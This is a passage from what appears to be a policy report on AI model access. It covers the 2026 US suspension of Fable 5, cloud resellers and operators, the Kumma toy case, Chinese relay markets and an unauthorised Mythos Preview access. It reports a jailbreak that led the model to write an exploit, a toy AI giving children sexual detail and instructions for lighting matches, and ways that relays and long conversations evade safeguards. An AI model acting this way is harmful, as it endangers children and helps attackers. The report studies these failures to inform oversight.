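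Withdrawing a capability is the most precise of these measures, and customers may not notice it. AI Central's *Grounded* describes a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that weakened the model's answers to requests about developing leading language models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page document. Developers found it within hours. Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users whenever it applied such a limit, but it kept the limit in place.

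### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to its Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the American government, the AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. According to a source close to Anthropic, cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had notified the government of the release several times and nobody objected.

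On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

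Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among those involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the bypass was narrow. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Anthropic left them running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Lutnick imposing export controls. By 9:59 p.m., requests to either model produced an error.

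Anthropic took just over four and a half hours to obey the order. Some news reports, including NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, say it had 90 minutes to comply, but that was the earlier deadline, which it missed.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. American citizens could have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it cut everyone off. It also asked Amazon's cloud platform to revoke access for all users in all regions, as a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows. A developer can revoke access selectively only if it knows enough about its customers to tell them apart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,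 Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they now need to check the nationality of their AI users.

### The government's reasons

Journalists who saw Lutnick's letter described it differently. Reuters reported that he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, although he cited laws about such uses (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). He may have named a risk without offering evidence for it.

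*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. It is unclear how they came to suspect this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the order.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote publicly that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (summarised in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also complained that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits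 on the military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, while Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether officials were targeting the company or just extremely hawkish.

### The critics

Two days after the shutdown, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had 54 signatories when Infosecurity Magazine published *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, and 126 when SC Media published *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories accepted that models like Fable were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but did not accept that they were uniquely good. They argued that Amazon's researchers had unlocked ordinary code checking, which programmers need to repair code,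 and that taking it away would hurt defenders most, since Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They wanted future rules to be made democratically and, according to Defense One (2026), enforced in a way that gives companies time to fix a problem.

Many of the signatories run companies that defend computer systems, so they had an interest in keeping a good tool. But one of them, Katie Moussouris, had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

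Anthropic's later tests support her. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Although Anthropic ran these tests itself, they are good evidence that the researchers had obtained nothing dangerous.

They are weaker evidence that Fable was safe. Fable had abilities that the other models lacked, and someone who had found one gap in its safeguards might find another that led to those abilities. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests, so that a small breach would let through only those. Officials had reason to want that checked, but it is harder to see why the check required barring every foreign user the same evening, after the government had not objected to the launch.

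The legal basis was doubtful too. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how nearly everyone uses these models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) makes the same point, that the weights stay in the United States while the capabilities are available worldwide. The Commerce Department had never used this power. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic objected but complied.

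### How the models came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable remained restricted (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the government mainly wanted to know who the users were, because it could check Mythos customers one by one.

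The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Restoring public access took more than two weeks, although the models had been withdrawn in an evening. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its partners abroad.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measure, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 model. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concerns about foreign nationals. Fable was available globally again, so the company had evidently fixed the jailbreak without separating customers by nationality.

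### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), people who started a new session got their usual model or Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable ended in an error. Programs that called Fable through the API stopped working until their developers switched them to another model.

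Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. Few of them could have rebuilt anything essential around it in three days, but the same order a year after launch would have done far more damage.

Some people upgraded their subscriptions to use Fable. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to those who subscribed or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Some American customers complained that they received nothing. Customers in the European Union had more success, because EU law lets consumers cancel a digital service within 14 days without giving a reason.

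### Ordinary retirement

Developers also withdraw models routinely, because old models occupy chips that newer ones could use. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Customers can use that time to test a replacement. After the model is retired, requests to it fail.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows why notice matters. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users objected that the new model was colder, and some had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 it gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them campaigned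 to keep it.

GPT-4o was still available through the API at that point. This suited businesses whose software depended on it, but it did little for people who missed it as a companion, because using the API takes some technical skill and does not include ChatGPT's stored memories.

A developer can bring back a retired model as long as it has kept the weights, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment on a retired model still needs the developer to run the model again.

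### What revocation cannot undo

Withdrawing a model only stops it from giving new answers. If someone used Fable to write an exploit on 10 June, they still had it on 13 June. People who used a model to find flaws also still know about them, which helps both intruders and defenders. Glasswing's partners, for example, could go on repairing the flaws Mythos had already found.

Withdrawing access to a model also doesn't affect other models already trained on its answers. If American agencies are right that Moonshot trained its Kimi models partly on Fable 5, some of what Kimi learned from Fable is now in downloadable weights that Anthropic cannot recall. Three days of public access is enough to start collecting answers for training, since MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

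Access is hardest to take back when someone steals the model's weights. The thief can run the model on their own computers, so closing accounts does not stop them and only inconveniences honest customers.

Revocation therefore works best against people who need the model repeatedly. It can stop an intruder who relies on the model to respond to each new obstacle in a victim's network, but not someone who needed a single answer and already has it. If a China-linked group did use Mythos, the June order could have stopped it from asking more questions but could not have taken back anything it had already collected.

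### Correction and dependence

The ability to revoke access lets developers correct mistakes they did not foresee. OpenAI could undo its flattering GPT-4o update, and Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable for every customer at once.

It also leaves customers dependent on other people's decisions. The US government could order this shutdown only because Anthropic was able to carry it out. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet, and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. In 2025, the US similarly withdrew Ukraine's access to satellite imagery.

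Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the Indian software company AppSquadz, told NDTV that businesses should diversify their AI suppliers as they do their cloud services. This protects a firm if one supplier fails or changes its policy. It helps much less against a government with authority over all the suppliers. Two weeks after the Fable order, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A French bank that wanted protection from the US government would need a supplier outside American control or a model it could run itself, and in 2026 that usually meant accepting a weaker model.

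More notice would make revocation less disruptive, but it would also give attackers more time, so a 60-day notice period suits retiring a model better than responding to an emergency. In an emergency, withdrawing one capability does less damage than withdrawing the whole model. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request to look for software flaws to Opus 4.8 while it trained a better classifier. That would have annoyed programmers but left everyone else's work unaffected. Sacks says the government asked for a fix, but neither side has said publicly whether they discussed such a stopgap.

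Part of the difficulty was that they had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. That might not have satisfied officials in June, who were also worried about what a second jailbreak might reveal.

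## Who enforces the rules when cloud platforms and apps stand between developer and user?

When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off the customers who used the model through Amazon's cloud. Many people who use a hosted model never deal with its developer. Marta's colleagues at the accounting firm, for instance, use one through their bookkeeping program. Suppose the program's maker buys access from Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud platform. A colleague's question then goes through the maker's software to Microsoft's servers, and OpenAI never receives it.

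### From developer to end user

In this example Microsoft is a reseller. The bookkeeping company is an operator, a business that builds a product on a hosted model and serves its own users. Each company has contracts only with the parties directly before and after it in the supply chain.

| | OpenAI (developer) | Microsoft (reseller) | Bookkeeping company (operator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With whom does it sign? | Microsoft | OpenAI and the bookkeeping company | Microsoft and Marta's firm |
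| Whose identity can it check? | Microsoft's | The bookkeeping company's | The firm's and its staff's |
| Whose text can it read? | Nobody's | Samples that its systems flag | Everything its program sends and receives |
| Whom can it block? | Nobody below Microsoft directly | The bookkeeping company | One employee or the whole firm |
| What does it mainly answer for? | How the model behaves in general | Running the service and policing its customers | What the program does for its users |

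OpenAI knows the model best but nothing about Marta's colleagues. The bookkeeping company knows them by name, but it may have no misuse specialists and little reason to look for misuse. Contracts usually make the operator responsible for its own product. Because they bind only the companies that sign them, whether an injured user could also sue Microsoft or OpenAI depends on the law where the user lives.

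Ansari's study of controls on models in use adds that any party in the chain may cause trouble. A user can spread requests over many false accounts, and an operator can lie about which model it runs. The bookkeeping company's filters may stop a dishonest user, but they offer no protection if the company itself is dishonest.

### What the cloud platforms' terms provide

On Azure, the operator must follow Microsoft's code of conduct and product terms. Microsoft states in its privacy documentation that OpenAI has no access to prompts and answers, and that Microsoft's copies of the models do not connect to any service OpenAI runs. Microsoft therefore enforces the rules itself. Its filters check each request and answer as they pass through, and a separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse. If that system finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's text for AI models to review,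 and Microsoft employees may review it too. Employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval.

Some customers can have the storage and the human review switched off. In 2024, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* reserved this option for customers who worked with a Microsoft account team, and restricted all customers to the uses they had selected on a registration form. Automated review continues for exempt customers, and if it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit their access or ask them to accept human review again. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. It accepts knowing less about what these customers write because it knows more about who they are. Knowing the customer helps if the customer is dishonest, but does little about a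 dishonest employee.

Amazon's cloud service for AI models, Bedrock, also separated developers from users. Amazon said in 2025 that it ran its own copies of the models, that their developers could not see customers' prompts, and that its abuse detection was fully automated. But customers had to accept the developer's licence as well as Amazon's terms, so Anthropic's usage policy covered Claude on Bedrock even though Anthropic could not read the requests that might break it. Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, also sold Claude under Anthropic's policy. For its own Gemini models, Google could keep prompts to investigate suspected abuse, but it exempted customers who paid by invoice and let others apply for an exemption.

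The strongest models now come with extra terms that apply on every cloud that sells them. Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026 applied on every platform that sold Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a bank could not avoid it by buying through Amazon. Public-sector teams must also be verified before they use Mythos through Amazon's government cloud. The alerts Anthropic receives through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards restore some of the information it loses when other companies resell its models.

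### What an operator may change

Operators shape a model mostly through a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to give these instructions more weight than the user's requests but less than the developer's own rules. The bookkeeping company can tell the model to discuss nothing but accounts. A clinic can loosen a default by asking for frank answers about drug doses. No operator can authorise sexual content about children, because the developers forbid it to everyone.

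Operators can also add their own filters, choose which model to use and, on some platforms, fine-tune it. On Azure, Microsoft tests a fine-tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it, and records only whether it passed. Customers who want weaker content filters need Microsoft's approval.

These permissions cover what an operator may remove, but developers have been vaguer about what it must add. OpenAI, for example, gives operators tools that detect harmful content, but the consumer researchers who tested the Kumma bear could not determine whether operators have to use them.

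### Company gateways

Large companies often put another layer between their staff and the model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway built at PayPal. By September it served more than 12,000 software developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day, using more than 100 models from several suppliers. PayPal hosts the open-weight models itself on servers in Google's cloud. Where possible, it gets Claude and Gemini through Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). An engineer's request to Claude can therefore pass through PayPal's gateway and Google's servers, and be subject to the rules of PayPal, Google and Anthropic.

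The engineer's program sends the gateway an internal PayPal credential. The gateway checks which part of the company the engineer currently works in, which models that part may use and how much of its budget remains. It then attaches the supplier's credential, which the engineer never sees, and forwards the request. For sensitive work, it can block personal or payment data, delete it, or replace it with placeholders and restore the original data later. If these checks stop working, the gateway rejects the request.

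This gives PayPal much finer control than any supplier has. It can restrict a new model to a pilot group or cut off one person. The supplier receives requests under a PayPal credential. If a supplier handles a tenth of PayPal's traffic, an engineer who sends it a million tokens in a day accounts for one token in 20,000. Counting alarms per account works badly when thousands of people share one account, and blocking the account would stop all of them.

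One remedy is for the gateway to pass on a scrambled identifier for each user. OpenAI's API has a field for this, so that OpenAI can block one of an operator's users without blocking the operator itself. This works only if the operator fills in the field honestly, and an operator that wanted to misuse the model could invent a new identifier for every request.

PayPal could search for misuse itself, since its records connect requests to people or applications. But the ten requirements Sasidharan and colleagues set for the gateway cover approved models, costs, data protection and reliability, and none concerns an employee who uses a model to harm somebody outside the company. PayPal built the gateway to solve its own problems, and a developer should not assume that a gateway also enforces the developer's policy.

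### The Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In 2025 it ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which FoloToy used as an ordinary customer. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its models directly.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys for its yearly toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group questioned the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, at first briefly and then for between ten minutes and an hour. It could fully test only three toys because the fourth could not hold an internet connection.

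In short exchanges, Kumma usually said a little about an awkward subject and moved on, but in long ones it discussed sexual practices in increasing detail and raised others that the researchers had not mentioned. It also told them where to look in a house for knives, pills and matches.

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) links OpenAI's response with Kumma's advice on finding and lighting matches. But Kumma, FoloToy's bear, gave step-by-step instructions for striking a match after the researchers had switched it to a model from the French company Mistral. Owners could make that switch on a web page, and the technology news site Futurism had found that FoloToy's documentation offered models from more than 20 companies. OpenAI's policy covered Kumma only while it ran on an OpenAI model, whereas FoloToy was responsible for the bear whichever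 model it used.

The other toys show how much the operator's choices can matter. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the xAI model of that name, also seems to rely partly on OpenAI. It refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept clear limits in long conversations. Murray and colleagues could not tell which models Curio used, so the comparison is imperfect. Miko 3, a small robot, usually remembered nothing between questions, so nobody could gradually lead it towards an unsuitable subject. It still told a researcher where to find matches when the user's age was set to five.

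PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, and within a week OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy first promised to withdraw Kumma and then, according to Futurism, stopped selling all its products while it did a safety audit. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, confirmed the withdrawal to CNN (CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025)).

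Kumma was soon back on sale. AFP reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy said it had added safeguards and improved its filters (Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*). In December, Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) reported that, according to PIRG, the relaunched bear no longer gave the earlier answers. The terms of OpenAI's suspension remained undisclosed.

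### Why a consumer group noticed first

OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". It gave no sign that its monitoring had caught Kumma before PIRG did.

Much of what Kumma said would have been acceptable in another product. An adult may ask GPT-4o about sexual practices, and a classifier that reads the answer cannot detect that a teddy bear is speaking it. The long conversations also made detection harder, because each answer went only a little further than the last. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

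OpenAI could have learned what FoloToy sold from the company's website, but it no longer reviewed ordinary applications before they went live, so no one there was required to check.

FoloToy was in the best position to notice the problem. It knew who its customers were, it could test the bear for an hour as easily as PIRG did, and every conversation depended on its product. But it was selling a companion that keeps children talking, and testing would have taken time and perhaps reduced sales. Its website did not claim strong safeguards. PIRG also had the bear and knew that children would use it, but gained nothing from the bear's success.

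PIRG's tests are good evidence that the toys' safeguards were weak, and a company should find such weaknesses before it sells a toy. The tests do not show that any child heard these answers. Adults introduced the sexual topics, and Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The toys also answered differently from one conversation to the next.

In some cases the developer cannot tell whether a product uses its model. When Ars Technica asked about another toymaker, Alilo, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no API traffic from Alilo's domain. OpenAI was investigating. Alilo might have bought access through an intermediary, or its toys might not have used an OpenAI model. If an intermediary had bought access to the model on Azure, OpenAI would have had no logs to search.

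### Contracts, warnings and customer checks

OpenAI's contract let it suspend FoloToy quickly, without going to court. FoloToy then withdrew its whole range, which was more than the suspension required. Bad publicity arrived at the same time, so nobody can say how much the suspension contributed to that decision. A contract also covers only the supplier's own model. Once Kumma had moved to Coze, OpenAI had no say over what the toy told children.

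The episode also did not lead developers to screen their customers much more closely. For its follow-up report of March 2026, PIRG tried signing up for developer access. According to Futurism, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers intended to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not stop PIRG from building the toy. Such questions are still useful because they give the developer written answers to compare with the finished product.

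The same report counted more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (2026). Some toys also used Google's Gemini API, although Google forbids its use in products for under-18s. In January, Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews media for families, tested AI toys and judged 27% of their answers unsuitable for children, even with the toys' safeguards in place.

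Developers and cloud companies could warn one another about bad customers. They often cannot share the customers' text, since Microsoft promises its customers that OpenAI will not see it, but an alert could instead name the customer, the kind of problem and its severity. A warning from OpenAI might have led ByteDance to test Kumma before supplying it. But suppliers would need a way to correct mistakes, because a small company wrongly reported to all of them could lose its whole business in a day. Competition law could also be an obstacle, as it is to sharing information on distillers.

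Cloud companies could also check their customers' identity more thoroughly. Ansari discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government should require this, as it does of banks, when a customer rents computing power to develop advanced AI. Only a few customers train models, and they are large and commit to long jobs. A hosted model receives an enormous number of small requests, many of them written by programs, so the same checks would cost more and reveal less. They would not have helped with Kumma, because FoloToy was a real company trading under its own name, and it would have been more useful to ask what the company was making.

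Identity checks help more against customers who hide their identity, because they make it harder to open the false accounts that unauthorised relays depend on. They don't stop a thief who uses a legitimate customer's login, since that customer has already passed the checks.

### Legal duties

The law can apply to an operator even if its supplier doesn't know it exists. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses one in its work. FoloToy would be the provider of Kumma's AI system, and a nursery that used the bear would be a deployer. Deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. These duties do not apply yet, and most chatbots are not classed as high-risk.

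The Act also requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to businesses that build on it, but it does not require those businesses to tell the developer what their products are for. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Kontosis, who finds that the Act focuses on developers and leaves responsibility for harm during deployment largely unresolved.

Some US states have put duties directly on operators. Since January 2026, a California law has required companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine when they might think otherwise, and to take extra precautions with users they know to be minors. Users injured by a violation can sue. Kumma, a bear that introduces itself as "your best AI friend", probably counts as a companion. But it had no setting for the user's age, and a company that never asks for users' ages can more easily argue that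 it did not know they were minors. A law that applied according to whom a product was designed for would rule out that argument.

Federal law requires parental consent before a company collects personal data online from children under 13. A letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cites PIRG's findings that some toys failed to obtain this consent (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Senators Duckworth and Gillibrand asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing unsuitable toys to parents (Office of Senator Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children from Risky, Age-Inappropriate AI*, 2026). Consent rules give a regulator a reason to examine the toymaker without waiting for a developer or cloud company to report it, though they would not have made Kumma's answers more suitable.

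## How often does access reach people who were meant to be excluded?

OpenAI admitted FoloToy as a customer and later suspended it. Hosted models are also used by people whom the developer never admitted. Many live in countries the developer does not serve, and others use stolen logins. In April 2026 a small group used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, though Anthropic had reserved it for selected organisations.

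Nobody has published an estimate of the share of a model's users who were meant to be excluded. Researchers have counted some of the servers that give them access, and a few incidents have become public.

### Whom Anthropic excludes

Anthropic's terms of service forbid the use of Claude in certain regions, including China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that companies from these regions kept using Claude, for example through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 it therefore barred any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. A Singapore firm with a 60% owner in Shenzhen would lose access, although Anthropic serves Singapore.

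Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would distil its models. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

In April 2026 Anthropic began checking some users' identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes document and selfie requirements much like those of its programme for security teams. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic applies the checks only to "a few use cases", and ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will face them. The limited use of these checks helps explain why Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality when the US government ordered it to in June.

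Anthropic needs a user's location to enforce the regional limit, company records to enforce the ownership rule, and a match between a person and a document to check identity. A relay is an unauthorised service that passes customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, and it withholds its customers' location, ownership and identity.

### The relay market

In May 2026, Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the Chinese relay market. A programmer in Chengdu sends requests to a relay's server abroad, pays in yuan and receives Claude's answers. The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and companies, so the AI laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation are only a small part of the market.

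Qian divides the trade into three layers. Suppliers at the top provide accounts, identities and means of payment. Relay operators in the middle run the servers and collect the money. Customers are at the bottom, and some of them resell their access. Few participants run more than one or two links in this chain, so a developer that shuts down one operator leaves its suppliers and customers in place. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

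Relays usually charge one yuan for usage that costs a dollar at Anthropic's official prices, a discount of roughly 86% at about seven yuan to the dollar. Part of the discount comes from accounts, some of them fraudulent, that cost the operators less than the official price. Operators can also save money by sending a request to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose.

The third source of income is the customers' requests and the answers they receive, all of which a relay can store. For programmers, these records may include company code and long accounts of how Claude solved a problem. Several Chinese developers say that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers and that the profit comes from the records. If so, a laboratory could buy Claude's answers without opening an account. Qian could not verify who buys the records or whether operators sell them systematically.

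She drew on informal conversations and desk research, which are suited to describing how the trade works but cannot show its size. She mentions that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and hints that Chinese users explain some of it. Singapore is also rich and has many technology companies, so the figure is weak evidence of Chinese use.

Other evidence about the market is also incomplete. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 services and found that 40% accept cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after an American company releases a model.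 Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, says its data cannot confirm what causes the rise. It also attributes the exclusion of Chinese users to the US government, but Anthropic's regional limits are in its own terms of service.

### Counting the relays

The largest count of relays comes from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for security threats. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting provider held more than about 11% of them, so a takedown by any one provider would have left most in place.

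The relay count does not show how many people each relay serves. In one cluster the researchers studied, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. At that rate, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses. But the cluster may not be typical, a whole office can share one address, and one customer can use several relays. Qian also mentions developers who built relays for their own use to protect their privacy, which a scan could count alongside the commercial ones.

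The scan probably missed some relays too. All but 58 of the first 10,867 it found ran one of two programs by the same developer, but an academic audit of similar services found that 11 of 17 ran mainly on a different family of software. Companies also use that family for legitimate purposes, so a server running it is not necessarily selling forbidden access.

Team Cymru could see the amount of traffic but not its content. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API over eight days and received about 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought this could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying but could not tell whether it was distillation. Ordinary programming seems at least as likely as distillation, because a coding assistant resends a long conversation with each step and often gets a short reply, whereas somebody collecting training data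 wants long answers.

### Do customers get the model they paid for?

For that academic audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the code behind published research for unofficial services that claim to provide models such as GPT-5, and found 17 of them in 187 papers. More than 60% of the papers had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

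The researchers tested three of the 17 services in depth, although Qian's article says they audited all of them. They asked each of the three for eight models and sent all 24 combinations questions designed to reveal which model was answering. In 11 of the 24 (46%), the answers looked like a different model's. For instance, when asked for GPT-5, two of the services returned answers that resembled those of a small open-weight Chinese model.

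The researchers also tested the method on services they had built themselves, where they knew the right answer. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, so testing 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false positive on average. However, four of the eleven failures matched a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, so not every failure shows an operator saving money.

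In their most quoted result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the three services. The fingerprinting test identified the right model at all three, though Qian presents the drop as evidence of model swapping. The three services matched Google's answers at almost identical rates, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or setting. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

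The tests included no Claude models, and services change quickly, so the percentages do not apply to the relays Team Cymru counted. Still, some people who pay for a forbidden model apparently never reach it, so a count of relays overstates how far the regional limits have failed. Customers have little way of knowing whether they received the real model.

### The Mythos Preview incident

A relay customer who reaches a public model gets roughly what the public gets, including the model's refusals. The consequences can be worse when an outsider reaches a model meant for vetted users, because the developer has relaxed that model's safeguards.

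Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The same day, members of a private Discord channel began using the model, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group got in through the contractor's environment. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

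The group reportedly built simple websites with Mythos and attacked nobody. Fortune (2026), again citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access and had used the model continuously since the release, about sixteen days earlier.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a supplier's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the contractor. This suggests the damage was limited, but it does not show that Anthropic had noticed the group before journalists did. Monitoring for computer attacks would have found little in requests for simple websites.

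The incident is little evidence of how well Anthropic vetted Glasswing's partners, because the group got in through a company that worked for Anthropic, not through a partner. A developer that admits only 50 organisations still has to consider that its own staff, its suppliers and their staff might use the model or let others in. David Lindner, a corporate security chief, told Fortune he was not surprised that outsiders had reached the model so quickly.

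As far as anyone has reported, hosting kept the group from taking the weights, and Anthropic could cut off its access once it knew where to look. It is harder to judge how common such cases are. This group talked to a journalist, which a criminal or an intelligence service would have had no reason to do. Officials also suspect that a China-linked group used Mythos, but they have published no evidence for this.

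### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure credentials

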